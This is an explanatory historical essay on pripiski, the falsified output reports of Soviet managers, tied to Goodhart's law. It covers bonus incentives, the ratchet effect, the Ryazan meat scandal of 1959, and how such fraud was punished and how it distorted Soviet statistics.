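# Pripiski: Falsified Plan Reports in the Soviet Union and Goodhart's Law

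## Soviet output targets and the ways managers gamed them

Pripiski (Russian for "add-ons") were nonexistent goods that Soviet managers and officials added to their reports to make it look as if they had fulfilled a production plan. Historians also call the practice plan fraud. The Soviet state owned nearly all industry and told each enterprise how much to produce. Its plans had the force of law, so deceiving the state about fulfilling them was a crime. The practice was common all the same. Everyone understood the verb *pripisyvat'*, "to add on", and a statistical official told an interviewer in 1989 that pripiski were "a system" that had survived decades of monitoring. The command economy took shape under Joseph Stalin at the end of the 1920s, and party investigators were already using the word in the 1930s.

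The economic historian Harrison (2016), in *Pripiski (plan fraud)*, uses the term "pripiski" fairly narrowly, for the non-existent output that a manager adds to true output to make a false claim. Suppose the plan requires 100 tons of steel, and the enterprise reports 100 tons but delivers 70. The missing 30 tons are the pripiski. The state purchaser would know it was 30 tons short, so the larger frauds needed accomplices.

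Soviet planning is a common illustration of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what it measured once it becomes a target. Charles Goodhart, an adviser at the Bank of England, formulated the law in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, writing that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". The popular version comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who wrote in 1997 about audits of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Goodhart had in mind a relation between two economic quantities that breaks down when a government manipulates one to change the other. Strathern's wording covers any number used to judge people's work, including Soviet output quotas.

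### From the Politburo to the factory

*Forging Success* (Harrison, 2010) describes how the Soviet state set output targets. The Politburo, the small committee at the head of the Communist Party, set overall priorities. Planners turned these into production quotas for ministries and regions, and the ministries and local authorities divided the quotas among factories, farms and offices.

Paul Gregory and Andrei Markevich studied the archives of the industrial commissariats, as the ministries were called until 1946. *Dysfunctions of Soviet economic ministries*, an essay on their findings, quotes their conclusion that the commissariats and their branch administrations did most of the actual planning, although textbooks put Gosplan, the State Planning Commission, at the centre. *Industrial Planning* (Markevich and Gregory, 2003) cites Eugene Zaleski, who compared Soviet plans with their results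 up to 1952 and concluded that the economy was not really "planned" at all, because officials allocated resources ad hoc after the leadership had adopted a plan. A factory director might therefore never receive promised materials, or might suddenly face a higher quota.

In 1957 the party leader, Nikita Khrushchev, replaced most of the industrial ministries with regional economic councils. The change disrupted supplies between regions, but fulfilling the plan was still the only important source of bonuses for managers.

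Quotas in industry, construction and transport were usually in rubles at fixed plan prices, while quotas for food and timber were in weight or volume. Many plans also set single totals in tons, square metres or ton-kilometres, because planners lacked the time and information to specify every size and grade that users needed.

Managers then reported their results back up the hierarchy, and their pay and reputation depended on those results. A director's immediate supervisors in the local party and government were poor checks on this reporting, since they too won promotion by showing smooth plan fulfilment below them. Stalin gave the job of finding out the truth to a few specialised agencies for planning, statistics and police work, and to the party control commission, which investigated wrongdoing by party members.

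### The bonus threshold

Managers wanted income, promotion and some freedom from interference, and nearly all of this depended on fulfilling the plan. The economist Joseph Berliner, whose figures Harrison uses, found that missing the monthly output target by one percentage point cost a factory director a bonus worth 20 to 50 percent of basic salary, and in individual cases as much as 200 percent.

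For example, a director with a basic salary of 1,000 rubles a month and a 30 percent bonus for fulfilling the plan would receive 1,300 rubles at 100 percent of plan, but only 1,000 at either 99 or 80 percent. Pay could rise again above 100 percent, because the state rewarded overfulfilment. A director who had actually reached 99 percent could therefore gain 300 rubles by inventing one percentage point of output, while a director at 80 percent would have to invent 20 points to get the same bonus.

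Money was only part of a director's incentive to report success. Other managers shared in the bonus, and sometimes the whole workforce received rewards or public recognition, so a director who reported success earned loyalty from the people best placed to expose a lie. Failure brought unwelcome attention from superiors, and repeated failure could lead to a reprimand, reassignment and lasting damage to a career.

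### Bargaining, hidden capacity and the ratchet

A manager could respond to a target in several ways besides working harder, and accounts of Soviet planning often run them together:

- bargaining for a low target before the plan period begins;
- hiding capacity, so that superiors do not learn how much the enterprise could make;
- distorted production, which means making real goods that count toward the target but serve users badly;
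- reporting output that does not exist.

Of the ways Soviet managers gamed output targets, only false reporting is pripiski. The distinctions matter because planners need a different remedy for each practice, and the evidence for some is much better than for others.

In Harrison's account, a rational manager tried to secure a lower quota before deciding how much to produce or how much to invent, and this bargaining was also the most important step. Directors had an advantage because they knew their factories' machines and stocks better than anyone in Moscow did. Gregory and Markevich found that subordinates used this advantage both to obtain easy plans and to send inaccurate information when a plan failed. Weitzman's *The New Soviet Incentive Model* analysed a reform that the Soviet authorities devised to counter such bargaining. The reform tied bonuses to how ambitious the target was as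 well as how fully it was met, to encourage managers to accept harder plans. This suggests that the authorities regarded low bids as a costly problem.

Directors kept surplus equipment, materials and workers, and some farms kept undeclared land, as insurance against supply failures and sudden quota increases. They hid these reserves because planners who discovered them would have ordered the enterprise to use them. A manager could report output truthfully while hiding how much more the enterprise could produce.

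Managers had another reason to hold back output. Planners took past performance into account when they set the next target, so a good result one year meant a harder plan the next. Firms foresee this revision and underproduce to avoid demanding targets later, which Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole call the ratchet effect.

A hypothetical workshop has a monthly plan of 100 units and can make 110 in a normal month or 104 when deliveries come late. If the manager makes 110 and the planners raise the plan to 110, the manager will lose the bonus whenever deliveries are late. If the manager stops at 100 and the plan stays there, the bonus is safe in either kind of month. The manager gives up the reward for overfulfilment, and in a normal month the economy loses ten units that the workshop could have made.

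Bain, Miller and colleagues, in *The ratchet, tautness, and managerial behavior in soviet-type economies*, question the conventional wisdom that a manager who receives a fixed bonus for meeting the target and an extra reward for exceeding it will produce below potential. One exception is a director who expects to leave before the next plan arrives, and so has little reason to fear that high output now will raise the next target and may as well collect the extra reward.

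The false reports in the archives show a trace of the same caution. Harrison gives the percentage of plan that managers falsely claimed in 16 cases investigated by the party control commission. The lowest claim was 100 percent and the median was 100.9. A manager could have invented 110 percent on paper as easily as 100, and it would have earned more. The bonus threshold explains why no claim fell below 100. Harrison uses the ratchet to explain why so few went far above it. That is plausible, but 16 detected cases are not many, and managers might also have kept their claims small to avoid notice.

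### Distorted production and the giant nail

The economist Alec Nove used the term "success indicators" for the numbers by which superiors judged an enterprise, and he devoted a paper to them, *The problem of "success indicators" in Soviet industry* (Nove, 1958). The standard example is steel sheet, which mills made too heavy because their plans were in tons. If a customer wanted sheet half as thick, the mill had to roll twice the area for the same credit toward its plan, so mills avoided orders for thin sheet. Factories made paper too thick and window glass too heavy for the same reason. Transport enterprises with plans in ton-kilometres sent lorries on useless journeys. In 1959 Khrushchev complained about chandeliers that were heavy because their makers had plans in tons, and about oversized sofas, which were the easiest way for a furniture factory to fulfil a plan in rubles.

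Nove called many of these examples "semi-anecdotal", which seems fair, but some are more specific. A chemical equipment factory in Tambov avoided switching to better models because they were lighter and its output was measured by weight.

Planners knew that managers gamed their targets, and they kept adding indicators. They required enterprises to produce a prescribed assortment, cut costs and stay within a wage limit. Each new requirement had its own side effects. Pressure to cut costs, for instance, discouraged managers from improving quality. As requirements multiplied, they also became more likely to conflict.

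The most famous example, the Soviet nail factory, is probably not a real case. In the usual telling, the factory had a quota for the number of nails and made huge quantities of tiny, useless ones. When Moscow changed the quota to weight, the factory made a few gigantic ones. The giant nail seems to come from a cartoon in the Soviet satirical magazine *Krokodil*, which several sources date to 1954. In the cartoon, a single enormous nail hangs from a crane. A worker asks who needs such a thing, and the manager answers that it doesn't matter, because the factory has met its nail plan all at once.

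Western magazines later told more sober versions of the story. In 1957 *Newsweek* placed it in the Volga city of Kuibyshev, where a manager supposedly made only small nails under a quota by number and only large ones under a quota by weight, and never any of medium size. It named neither the factory nor the manager. Time's *Russia*, a report on the Soviet economy in 1964, presents the story only as a hypothetical about what a nail factory tends to do "if" its output is measured one way or another. Nobody seems to have produced a record of an actual factory. The cartoonist may have been exaggerating a true incident, and the steel mills certainly behaved in similar ways, but the nail story is much weaker evidence than the steel sheet example.

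### Why a manager would mix production with lies

A steel mill that rolls its sheet too thick reports its tonnage accurately, but tonnage is no longer a good measure of how much useful steel it has made. With pripiski, the reported tonnage itself is false. Managers could use either method to reach the same target, and Harrison's account of false reporting starts from that observation.

In that account, a manager who must report a fulfilled quota can reach it through production, deception or both. Production takes materials and effort. Deception also takes effort, along with favours to the people who must keep quiet, and it carries a risk of punishment. Harrison assumes diminishing returns to both, so each extra real ton is harder to make than the one before, and each extra invented ton is harder to hide. A manager who wants to minimise the total burden will stop producing when one more real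 ton would be a greater burden than one more false one.

A small example shows how this works. The formula and the numbers are illustrative, and nobody has estimated them from Soviet data. Let x be real output, d false output and Q the quota, and let k be the cost of lying relative to the cost of producing. The manager chooses x and d to minimise

x²/2 + kd²/2, subject to x + d = Q.

One more unit of real output costs x, and one more unit of false output costs kd. Total cost is lowest when these are equal, so x = kd. Substituting this into x + d = Q gives d = Q/(k+1).

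| Case | Quota Q | Cost of lying k | Real output x | False output d | Total cost | Cost of full honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 9 | 90 | 10 | 4,500 | 5,000 |
| Higher quota | 120 | 9 | 108 | 12 | 6,480 | 7,200 |
| Costlier lying | 100 | 19 | 95 | 5 | 4,750 | 5,000 |

Raising the quota from 100 to 120 increases real output from 90 units to 108, but it also increases false output from 10 to 12. This makes it somewhat harder to judge plan tension, meaning how demanding a plan is compared with what an enterprise can really produce, because a tighter plan increases both production and falsification. Heavier penalties for false reporting or better rewards for informers move the manager back toward production. If a bad harvest doubles the cost of real output while the quota is 100, false output rises from 10 to about 18 and real output falls from 90 to about 82.

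Harrison concludes from this kind of reasoning that all managers lie to some extent all the time, and that complete honesty is never their best choice. In the example, this follows from the assumption that when d is zero, one more unit of false output costs almost nothing. The last unit of real output costs 100, so a manager always gains by inventing a little.

Suppose instead that any lie carries a fixed penalty of 600, from conscience or fear of the courts. With k at 9 and a quota of 100, lying saves 500, which is less than the penalty, so the manager stays honest. With a quota of 120, it saves 720, and the manager goes from inventing nothing to inventing 12 units. Some managers would then be honest, but a modest increase in plan tension could lead many of them to start lying at once.

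The example also takes the quota as given, although managers bargained over it. It covers only one period, so it leaves out the ratchet. And it treats k as a fixed property of the manager's situation, although how much a manager stood to lose by lying depended heavily on whether buyers and superiors would go along with it.

Harrison is most troubled that the simple model leaves out imitation. The model implies that deception should rise and fall with outside shocks such as harvests and supply failures, but the archival cases came in waves with no obvious trigger in economic conditions. Harrison suggests that managers, unsure of the risks, watched what others were getting away with and copied them. In the example, a manager who sees neighbours falsify their reports without consequences might lower the estimate of k from 9 to 4. With a quota of 100, false output then doubles to 20, though neither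 the plan nor the factory has changed, and other managers have another example to copy.

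## How output was falsified, from borrowed production to meat counted twice

A Soviet manager who invented output usually had to keep the buyer quiet about the missing goods. Harrison sorts the frauds in the party control commission's files by how managers dealt with this problem, from safest to riskiest. The safest method needed no outside help, while the riskiest involved farms, buyers, shops and party officials, and led to one of the most notorious scandals in Soviet history, in Ryazan province in 1959.

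### Hidden reserves

The safest method was to meet the plan from hidden reserves. A textile factory near Vladimir used machines it was not supposed to have, and a cotton farm in Uzbekistan sowed land it had not declared. The output was real, so this was not pripiski in the narrow sense, but the productivity figures were false and the law treated them as deception. If a farm grows 300 tons on 120 hectares but declares only 100, it reports a yield of 3 tons per hectare instead of 2.5.

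Harrison found just five cases in which only people inside the enterprise had to keep quiet about the false reports. In all five, the manager was also breaking other rules, and an insider had complained about corruption, nepotism or some other abuse.

### Borrowing from next month

A manager without reserves could report unfinished work as finished and complete it in the next period. The buyer had to sign for goods that had not arrived, in effect lending them to the supplier. Harrison explains that buyers agreed because they needed the supplier's goodwill and feared even worse treatment if they refused. The arrangement broke down if the arrears piled up, or if the buyer's own quota rose and it could no longer do without the missing goods.

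In 1943, tank factory no. 255 in Chelyabinsk, a centre of war production in the Urals, counted output from the next month toward the current month's plan. On 31 August it told Moscow that it had fulfilled its August plan, but it did not complete the plan until 15 September. That left only half a month for September's tanks, and 44 percent of the quota was still unfilled at the end of the month. A provincial party secretary told the director, Moroz, to make up the difference by 5 October. On 2 October Moroz reported 100.3 percent fulfilment, but the factory did not reach the September target until 15 October. It reported no output for the first two weeks of October because it had already credited that work to September.

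The factory was still making a month's worth of tanks every month, about two weeks late, so it was not falling further behind. But on 6 October the minister for the tank industry congratulated it on third place in a national competition. The workers were indignant because they knew they had not earned the prize. Harrison recounts that Moroz then tried to hide both the minister's message and the fact that the prize was for September. The workers' grumbling probably exposed the scheme.

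Borrowing output from the following month may also have misled people who study Soviet industry. Soviet factories were notorious for "storming", a frantic rush at the end of the month after weeks of idleness. A factory that spends the first half of each month finishing the previous month's order will show the same pattern in its reports. Harrison asks whether storming ever existed or was just a story managers told to hide borrowed output, and leaves the question open.

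### Flats without floors

Other managers never intended to make up the shortfall. A transport depot invented journeys for its drivers, and a furniture factory reported its output at provisional prices that were higher than the final ones. Passing off substandard goods as good ones was also common. Unlike distorted production, this required a false report, because someone had to certify defective goods as sound or unfinished goods as finished. The manager had no partner in the deception and had to hope that the buyer would be careless or unable to prove the defect. Some managers planned to be in another job by the time anyone noticed.

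In the last days of December 1960, city leaders in Chelyabinsk accepted 36 apartment blocks as finished, with 50,000 square metres of housing. The blocks lacked floors, plaster, water, drains and heating, and some had no roofs. The government had promised in 1957 to end the housing shortage within 10 to 12 years, and local officials were under pressure for quick results. In each year from 1958 to 1960, the city completed more than half of its annual housing plan in December. Repairs cost 16 million rubles for the new housing of 1958 and 11 million for that of 1959. The city executive shared out a million-ruble bonus for 1959, although it had illegally reduced its construction plan and failed to complete even the reduced plan properly.

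The tenants protested about this, whereas a state purchasing office might have kept quiet. The press took up the story, but the provincial party defended the officials. The party control commission began its investigation because the press criticism had changed nothing.

### Selling potatoes that did not exist

The largest frauds were joint schemes between seller and buyer, almost all of them in the countryside. The seller did not have to fear that the buyer would expose the fraud, because it fulfilled the buyer's plan too.

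In one version, the buy-back, a farm sold produce that it promised to "store" and deliver later. The state buyer issued a storage certificate and paid. If the farm failed to deliver, it had to buy the missing produce back at the higher retail price. Sometimes both sides expected this from the start, and the certificate recorded goods that did not exist.

In 1960 the western provinces of Ukraine had to send 607,000 tons of potatoes to the industrial east. By 1 November they were 147,000 tons short, and the Ukrainian government agreed to accept storage certificates for potatoes that farms would ship in the spring. Officials in the Ovruch district met the local farm managers on 12 November and wrote certificates for 2,000 tons. The procurement office paid the farms 340 rubles a ton, or 680,000 rubles in all. In spring the farms had no potatoes to ship, so they bought them back on paper at 700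 rubles a ton, or 1.4 million rubles in all.

The farms could now show that they had met their potato plan, and the procurement office could show 2,000 tons bought and resold at the planned margin. The farms had lost 720,000 rubles, and people in the eastern cities went without the potatoes. Investigators named five officials who knew about the scheme and found similar ones for milk and butter elsewhere in the province.

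In the other version, which Harrison calls the carousel, real goods were sold more than once. In December 1958 officials in Krasnyi Kholm, northwest of Moscow, told a dozen farm managers to pool their cash and send people to buy dairy products in shops as far away as Leningrad. The farms then sold these to the state as their own. They brought back a ton and a half, about 4 percent of the district's annual plan of 38.4 tons. Similarly, one Leningrad brewery bought 1.7 million rubles' worth of malt from another and sold a similar quantity back, and both counted the sales toward their plans. This added only a percent or two to each brewery's quarterly result, just enough to lift it over 100 percent.

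Joint schemes involved more than 12 people on average, while the other methods averaged five at most. Harrison argues that conspiracies had an ideal size. A very small group cannot get everyone who knows the truth to tell the same story, and a very large one is likely to contain a traitor. In the trials of 1946–47, groups of three to five defendants are rarer than a smooth distribution would predict, and Harrison infers that they were the best at escaping detection. But prosecutors also chose whom to charge, and the gap is much less obvious in the party's own investigations. A large rural scheme could fail even without a traitor, because a district could cover its shortfall by buying from its neighbours only if they were not doing the same.

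### The Ryazan pledge

Ryazan, a farming province southeast of Moscow, had about 1.5 million people in 1959. Aleksei Larionov had been its party leader since 1948. In *Scandal in Riazan*, Gorlizki (2013) reconstructs what happened there from party reports and transcripts of closed meetings.

Khrushchev wanted the Soviet Union to catch up with the United States in meat production, which meant roughly tripling output. Ryazan had reported tripling its milk yields between 1953 and 1958, so it seemed a good place to start. Local officials later testified that cheating on milk had also been widespread.

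The plan for 1959 was 51,000 tons of meat, slightly more than the 48,400 tons of the year before. On 30 December 1958 the provincial party conference publicly pledged to deliver 75,000 tons, and Larionov phoned Khrushchev with the news. Three days later an official arrived from Moscow with a request, supposedly from Khrushchev, to raise the pledge to three annual plans, or 150,000 tons. Larionov accepted, and *Pravda* printed the new figure on its front page on 9 January.

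By 1 October Ryazan was 25,000 tons short of fulfilling its meat plan twice. It then reported 26,300 tons in ten days. There were not enough cattle left to fulfill the plan a third time, but Larionov created a "meat commission" under V. P. Zenin, the provincial party secretary for agriculture. Its members phoned district leaders at eleven at night and demanded 600 tons by nine the next morning. On 16 December Ryazan announced that it had delivered 150,000 tons. The national press celebrated, and Larionov then pledged 200,000 tons for 1960.

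The province had actually produced about 60,000 tons. This exceeded the original plan of 51,000, although some of the meat came from light and young animals that the farms needed as reserves. If Ryazan had never made the pledge, it could probably have truthfully reported beating its plan.

### Where the other 90,000 tons came from

Ryazan bought about 39,500 tons elsewhere for 237 million rubles. Its agents bought in neighbouring provinces and even in Moscow shops. These purchases were largely legal and went through the normal accounts, and the people who made them ran little risk. In May 1960 the head of the provincial government admitted that the purchases added nothing to the country's food supply.

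Officials counted another 31,200 tons of cattle as delivered but left the animals on the farms. A government resolution of August 1959 allowed farms to count the weight of underfed animals toward the current year's plan and then keep them for fattening. Only the weight they gained afterwards was supposed to count toward the next plan. Ryazan's original limit was 10,000 tons, and Zenin later said Khrushchev had personally approved the increase. Investigators found that officials had counted the full weight of some animals twice and had invented others.

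The last 16,800 tons were reported using false receipts, in what officials called "non-goods transactions". A province could release half of its above-plan meat to local people through village cooperatives. In Ryazan the cooperatives sold most of it back to the farms, which delivered it to the state again as new meat. One ton could be reported as two, or as three if the cycle was repeated. The same paperwork could also be completed without any meat changing hands. Gorlizki thinks 16,800 tons is probably an underestimate.

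These figures add up to a little under 150,000 tons. Kometchikov's study of a neighbouring province, *The Tula's «Ryazan affair»* (2022), gives almost the same breakdown. The purchased meat was real, though produced elsewhere, so the amount of pripiski in the narrow sense is smaller than the headlines suggest. It was at least the 16,800 tons on false receipts, plus an unknown share of the 31,200 tons of cattle.

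### "Where is the meat?"

On 8 April 1960 Aleksei Evtiukhin, who worked for the procurement office in the Skopin district of Ryazan, wrote to Khrushchev and to the party control commission. He said the village shops had registered more than a million rubles in sales and 160,000 in profits within three or four days. All the paperwork was in order, but he asked where the meat was.

The district party leader, F. S. Ponomarev, called a meeting of 43 people on 13 May. Thirteen speakers, including farm chairmen and heads of local councils, used confidential information about Evtiukhin's past to portray him as a drunkard and a degenerate, and all of them wanted him out of the party. Ponomarev also collected more than 60 signatures from local dignitaries who called the letter slander. Evtiukhin got scared and backed down.

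Signatures like these persuaded officials. Averkii Aristov, the senior party official in Moscow who dealt with Ryazan, later said that he had dismissed a convincing report from another district because about 60 people had signed a denial. "How could we not believe, when so many comrades had signed?" he asked. Larionov also used his connections to stop inspections. When the statistical office sent two officials to find out how 26,300 tons had appeared in ten days, he successfully demanded their recall.

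Evtiukhin was not the only target. Kometchikov describes how Larionov had officials hunt down people who had written critical letters, expel them from the party and dismiss them from their jobs. He even gave this task to the provincial head of the KGB, the security police, whose role party leaders in Moscow later condemned. At a party meeting after the scandal, the KGB chief said he had wanted to look into the complaints but Larionov had refused. Much of the evidence about Ryazan similarly comes from officials who were explaining themselves after Larionov's death and had good reason to blame him.

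### Debts, a suicide and a purge

By the summer of 1960 there were too many leaks to suppress. Larionov was drinking heavily and often absent from work. He killed himself on 22 September, on the eve of his dismissal. Harrison misdates the suicide to January 1961, when the scandal became public.

The collective farms owed almost 350 million rubles. Harrison quotes figures from the historian Oleg Khlevniuk, who found that on 1 October 1960 the farms had only 2.6 million in the bank. Many could no longer pay their members, who stopped coming to work.

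The leadership in Moscow then produced a misleading report of its own. Dmitrii Polianskii, a member of the party's top committee, told a closed meeting in early December that Ryazan had not fulfilled even a second plan, let alone a third. A week later Aristov sent regional leaders across the country an account in which Ryazan had fulfilled two plans. The later account protected Khrushchev, who had praised Larionov in public, and put the blame on the meat commission.

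Five leading officials in the province lost their party membership, but nobody there stood trial. Outside the province, Aristov lost his post, and investigations led to the largest purge of regional party leaders in the post-Stalin era. When Khrushchev's colleagues removed him in October 1964, Leonid Brezhnev told him he was to blame for the Ryazan affair.

### Pressure from above or trust among accomplices

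The usual explanation for Ryazan is pressure from above. Khrushchev set an impossible goal, Larionov bullied his subordinates into accepting it, and they falsely reported output they could not produce. Plenty of testimony supports this. One official recalled that Larionov threatened to throw him out of the window for raising the subject of deception.

The fraud needed hundreds of people to forge papers and keep quiet. Gorlizki thinks they took the risk because they trusted one another, and that pressure alone cannot explain it. Larionov had spent a decade promoting a circle of district leaders and protecting them from punishment. Gorlizki identifies 18 district leaders as Larionov's allies in 1956, and 15 of them were still in post in May 1960. The five districts with the most false receipts all belonged to his inner circle. In Sasovo, the worst of them, false receipts accounted for 2,129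 of the 10,090 tons reported. When an inspector found irregularities there, Larionov had the inspector fired.

To test this explanation, Gorlizki compares Ryazan with Kirov, a farming province northeast of Moscow that competed with Ryazan for first place in meat. Kirov's party leader, Aleksandr Pcheliakov, was at least as much of a bully as Ryazan's, but he also dismissed people constantly. In 1954–55 he replaced 40 district first secretaries in a province with 42 districts, and another 42 between 1956 and 1959. When allegations of fraud surfaced in 1960, he blamed the officials of two districts and urged the prosecutor to charge them.

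| Source of meat counted for 1959 | Ryazan (tons) | Kirov (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases | 39,500 | about 37,000 |
| Cattle counted but left on farms | 31,200 | 3,100 |
| False receipts | at least 16,800 | under 1,000 |

Ryazan and Kirov bought similar amounts of meat, the low-risk way to inflate the total. But Ryazan counted ten times as much cattle that had never left the farms as Kirov did, and at least sixteen times as much meat on false receipts. The gap widens with the risk of the method, which fits Gorlizki's explanation well. If officials in Kirov had simply been under less pressure, one would expect all three of its figures to be lower than Ryazan's.

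The comparison still covers only two provinces, and the pressure on them was not identical. Ryazan had promised Khrushchev three plans on the front page of *Pravda*. Pcheliakov made a comparably wild pledge only in 1960, when he raised Kirov's target to 180,000 tons, and false receipts stayed below 900 tons in the first half of that year. This supports Gorlizki, although Ryazan had taken its most desperate measures in the last months of the year, and by the autumn of 1960 investigators were already at work. Gorlizki also admits that trust is hard to observe directly. Turnover may have been low partly because the fraud made Ryazan's leaders look successful. But fear or self-interest does not easily explain why seven district leaders met secretly in a wood on 15 September 1960, when Larionov's career was clearly over, to plan an appeal on his behalf.

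The two explanations are compatible. The pledge created a shortfall of 90,000 tons, and Larionov's network made it possible to hide much of it. Kometchikov adds that farms in the region lacked the machinery, buildings and money to raise output quickly, and that Moscow refused most requests for more, so provincial leaders had few tools besides party campaigns and pressure.

Neighbouring Tula, the subject of Kometchikov's study, had pledged to double its meat in 1959. In January 1960 its leader admitted that the province had reached only 73 percent of its pledge, even though it had sold the state 32 percent more meat than the year before. He told local officials that Tula had fallen seriously behind Ryazan, where conditions were no better, and must aim higher. The province set out to deliver three annual plans in 1960. Pcheliakov similarly excused his own pledge in Kirov by saying that it was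 hard to hold back when other provinces were promising three plans.

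## How common falsification was, how it was punished and what it did to Soviet statistics

Ryazan was an extreme case and a poor guide to how often ordinary managers falsified their reports. Until the archives opened, Western economists had to rely on the censored Soviet press and on émigrés. Joseph Berliner's informants told him that "taking a figure out of the air" was a great crime that managers rarely risked, although they often reported some of the next month's output early. Stephen Shenfield and Philip Hanson interviewed former statistical staff and concluded in 1986 that pripiski were "widespread, but not as a general rule large". Susan Linz heard much the same from émigrés two years later. Nearly all of them knew about falsified reports except the accountants, who perhaps had the most reason to deny knowing.

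Harrison points out that the Soviet authorities let only fairly junior staff emigrate, and that many of these emigrants knew about frauds only at second hand. A factory bookkeeper would have heard about small frauds but might never have heard about a scheme run by a provincial party secretary. The interviews are therefore better evidence that small frauds were common than that large ones were rare.

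### What the archives add

Harrison assembled two sets of cases from the archives. One consists of 59 trials for offences committed between 1943 and 1947, which the justice ministries of the Soviet republics summarised for Moscow. The other consists of 101 complaints that the party control commission investigated between 1943 and 1962, 88 of which it found proven.

| | Trials | Party investigations |
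|---|---|---|
| Proven cases | 59 | 88 |
| People accused | 163 | 454 |
| Mean fraud, percent of plan | 25 (10 cases) | 22 (29 cases) |
| Median fraud, percent of plan | 22 | 16 |
| Mean loss to the state, rubles | 124,000 (29 cases) | 1,675,000 (46 cases) |
| Median loss to the state, rubles | 20,000 | 329,000 |

These frauds were large compared with the pay of the average Soviet public employee, who earned about 570 rubles a month in 1946 and 1,000 in 1961. But the fraud averages rest on few cases. Only ten of the trial summaries give the fraud as a share of the plan, and a handful of enormous losses raise the mean for the party investigations.

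The cases are also not a random sample. Russia held 121 of the 160 known trials and summarised only about a quarter of them, probably favouring the serious ones. In the late 1950s the party control commission received more than 10,000 petitions a year on all subjects and investigated about 1,000. Nobody knows how it chose them, and its files lack some of the cases it listed in its report to the 1961 party congress. In the later encyclopedia entry, Harrison describes the archival records as "selected as typical". That is hard to reconcile with the interviews, because it would mean a typical fraud covered about a fifth of the plan. It seems more likely that the biggest frauds were the ones that reached Moscow.

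### One minor fraud in a thousand

The Soviet Union had tens of thousands of enterprises, yet the commission's files contain fewer than 100 proven cases from twenty years. In a footnote, Harrison makes a rough estimate of how many small frauds are missing. The calculation needs three numbers:

- r, the share of major frauds that reached the files, which Harrison assumes is one third;
- a, the number of major frauds in the files for each minor one, which is 19 if the smallest 5 percent of cases count as minor;
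- b, the number of minor frauds that managers actually committed for each major one, which Harrison takes to be 17.

The share of minor frauds that reached the files is then r/(a × b), or about 1 in 969. For every 19 major frauds, the files contain one minor fraud. If those 19 are a third of all major frauds, managers committed 57. If they committed 17 minor frauds for each major one, they committed 969 minor frauds, of which one is in the files.

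Harrison's weakest number is 17, which he takes from Daniele Fanelli's 2009 review of surveys of scientists. About 2 percent of the scientists admitted to fabricating data, and 34 percent, 17 times as many, admitted to less serious practices such as dropping data points. Fanelli counted people who had done something at least once, but Harrison needs a count of frauds, and a manager could file a false report every month. The categories also don't match well, because inventing a single ton of steel is a minor fraud by Harrison's standard, while inventing a single measurement counts as fabricating data, the more serious offense in Fanelli's review. Scientists also lacked the managers' incentive to tell small lies to reach a bonus threshold.

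The true ratio could be well above or below 17. If managers committed five minor frauds for each major one, about 1 in 285 minor frauds reached the files, and if the two were equally common, 1 in 57 did. So Harrison's conclusion that most minor frauds went unrecorded doesn't depend on the surveys of scientists, but the figure of one in a thousand does. The calculation also assumes rather than shows that minor frauds outnumbered major ones, and the evidence for that still comes from the émigrés.

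### Prison for some, a reprimand for most

In a secret decree of 16 July 1946, the government called pripiski a "criminal, anti-state practice" and condemned the "liberalism" of prosecutors and courts. The 160 trials took place between October 1946 and June 1947. In the first four months the courts convicted 242 of 249 defendants. Most went to prison, and four received death sentences. When local courts gave suspended sentences, Moscow appealed against them.

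The campaign was over within months. In June 1947 Russia's justice minister asked to stop sending monthly reports because there were hardly any new cases. The campaign was also tiny by Stalin's standards. A campaign against bribery led to more than 5,000 sentences in 1947, and under a new law on theft of state property the courts sent more than 300,000 people to prison for at least six years in 1948 alone.

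Harrison used the trial summaries to see what made sentences longer. Each additional defendant added about five months to the average sentence in a case, and more than a year to the longest one, after allowing for the size of the fraud. The courts apparently treated conspiracy as an offence in its own right. Larger frauds also brought longer sentences, but Harrison considers the evidence for this fragile. Doubling the distance from Moscow added about seven months to the average sentence, though this effect is hard to separate in the data from a general leniency toward defendants in the Russian republic.

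Most managers belonged to the party. A court could not try party members until the party expelled them, which it rarely did. Four out of five proven party cases ended in reassignment to another job or a milder penalty, such as a reprimand, and investigators considered prosecution in only one case in seven. Yet the average loss in these cases was more than 13 times the average in the trials. Harrison found no relation between the penalty and the size of the fraud, the method or the number of people involved.

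The party cases also involved more senior people. Local party leaders, government officials and ministry staff made up 92 of the 454 people accused in them, but only 9 of the 163 defendants in court. This fits the complaint of the statistical official interviewed in 1989 that the authorities pursued petty targets and eased off on more important ones.

Harrison gives several reasons for this leniency. Experienced managers were scarce, and their superiors had often joined in the fraud. Leaders also knew that some plans were impossible, and it was easier to tolerate a false report than to admit the mistake of setting them. Harrison argues that lying was better for consumers in Ryazan than honestly fulfilling the pledge, because Larionov would have had to slaughter still more of the herd to fulfil it. That is probably right, although abandoning the pledge would have been better than either.

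People who reported fraud had much less protection than those who committed it. Whistleblowers usually complained about colleagues or immediate superiors, who could retaliate long before anyone in Moscow stepped in. The law of June 1947 made it a crime not to report the theft of state property, which the historian James Heinzen takes as a sign that the authorities knew how reluctant people were to inform.

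The Ryazan affair led to a second crackdown. In May 1961 the government introduced prison terms of up to three years for false accounting, which was mild compared with the ten-year terms and death sentences of 1946–47. Harrison treats 1961 as another period of zero tolerance, but the evidence is weaker than for 1946–47, since many officials received only a reprimand and only a few went to trial. In most years, a manager who falsified a report faced a small chance of detection and a light penalty if caught. Research on crime generally finds that the certainty of punishment deters more than its severity, so occasional harsh sentences were a poor substitute for regular enforcement.

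### Did managers cheat equally every year?

Western economists measuring Soviet growth needed to know whether the degree of falsification changed over time. If managers always overstated output by the same percentage, reported output would be too high but its growth rate would be correct. In 1956 Alec Nove argued that there was no reason to think managers lied more in one year than in another, an assumption economists call equal cheating.

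For example, suppose real output grows by 4 percent, from 100 to 104. If managers add 5 percent in both years, reported output also grows by 4 percent, from 105 to 109.2. If they add 2 percent in the first year and 5 percent in the second, it grows by about 7 percent, from 102 to 109.2. But if the same increase in cheating is spread over twenty years, reported growth averages about 4.15 percent a year, only slightly too high.

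In 1960, Gregory Grossman wrote that the assumption of equal cheating sat on an "unmerited throne", because economists had adopted it for convenience and for lack of alternatives. He and later Shenfield suspected that managers with harder plans falsified more because they had more to hide, but neither had the data to test this.

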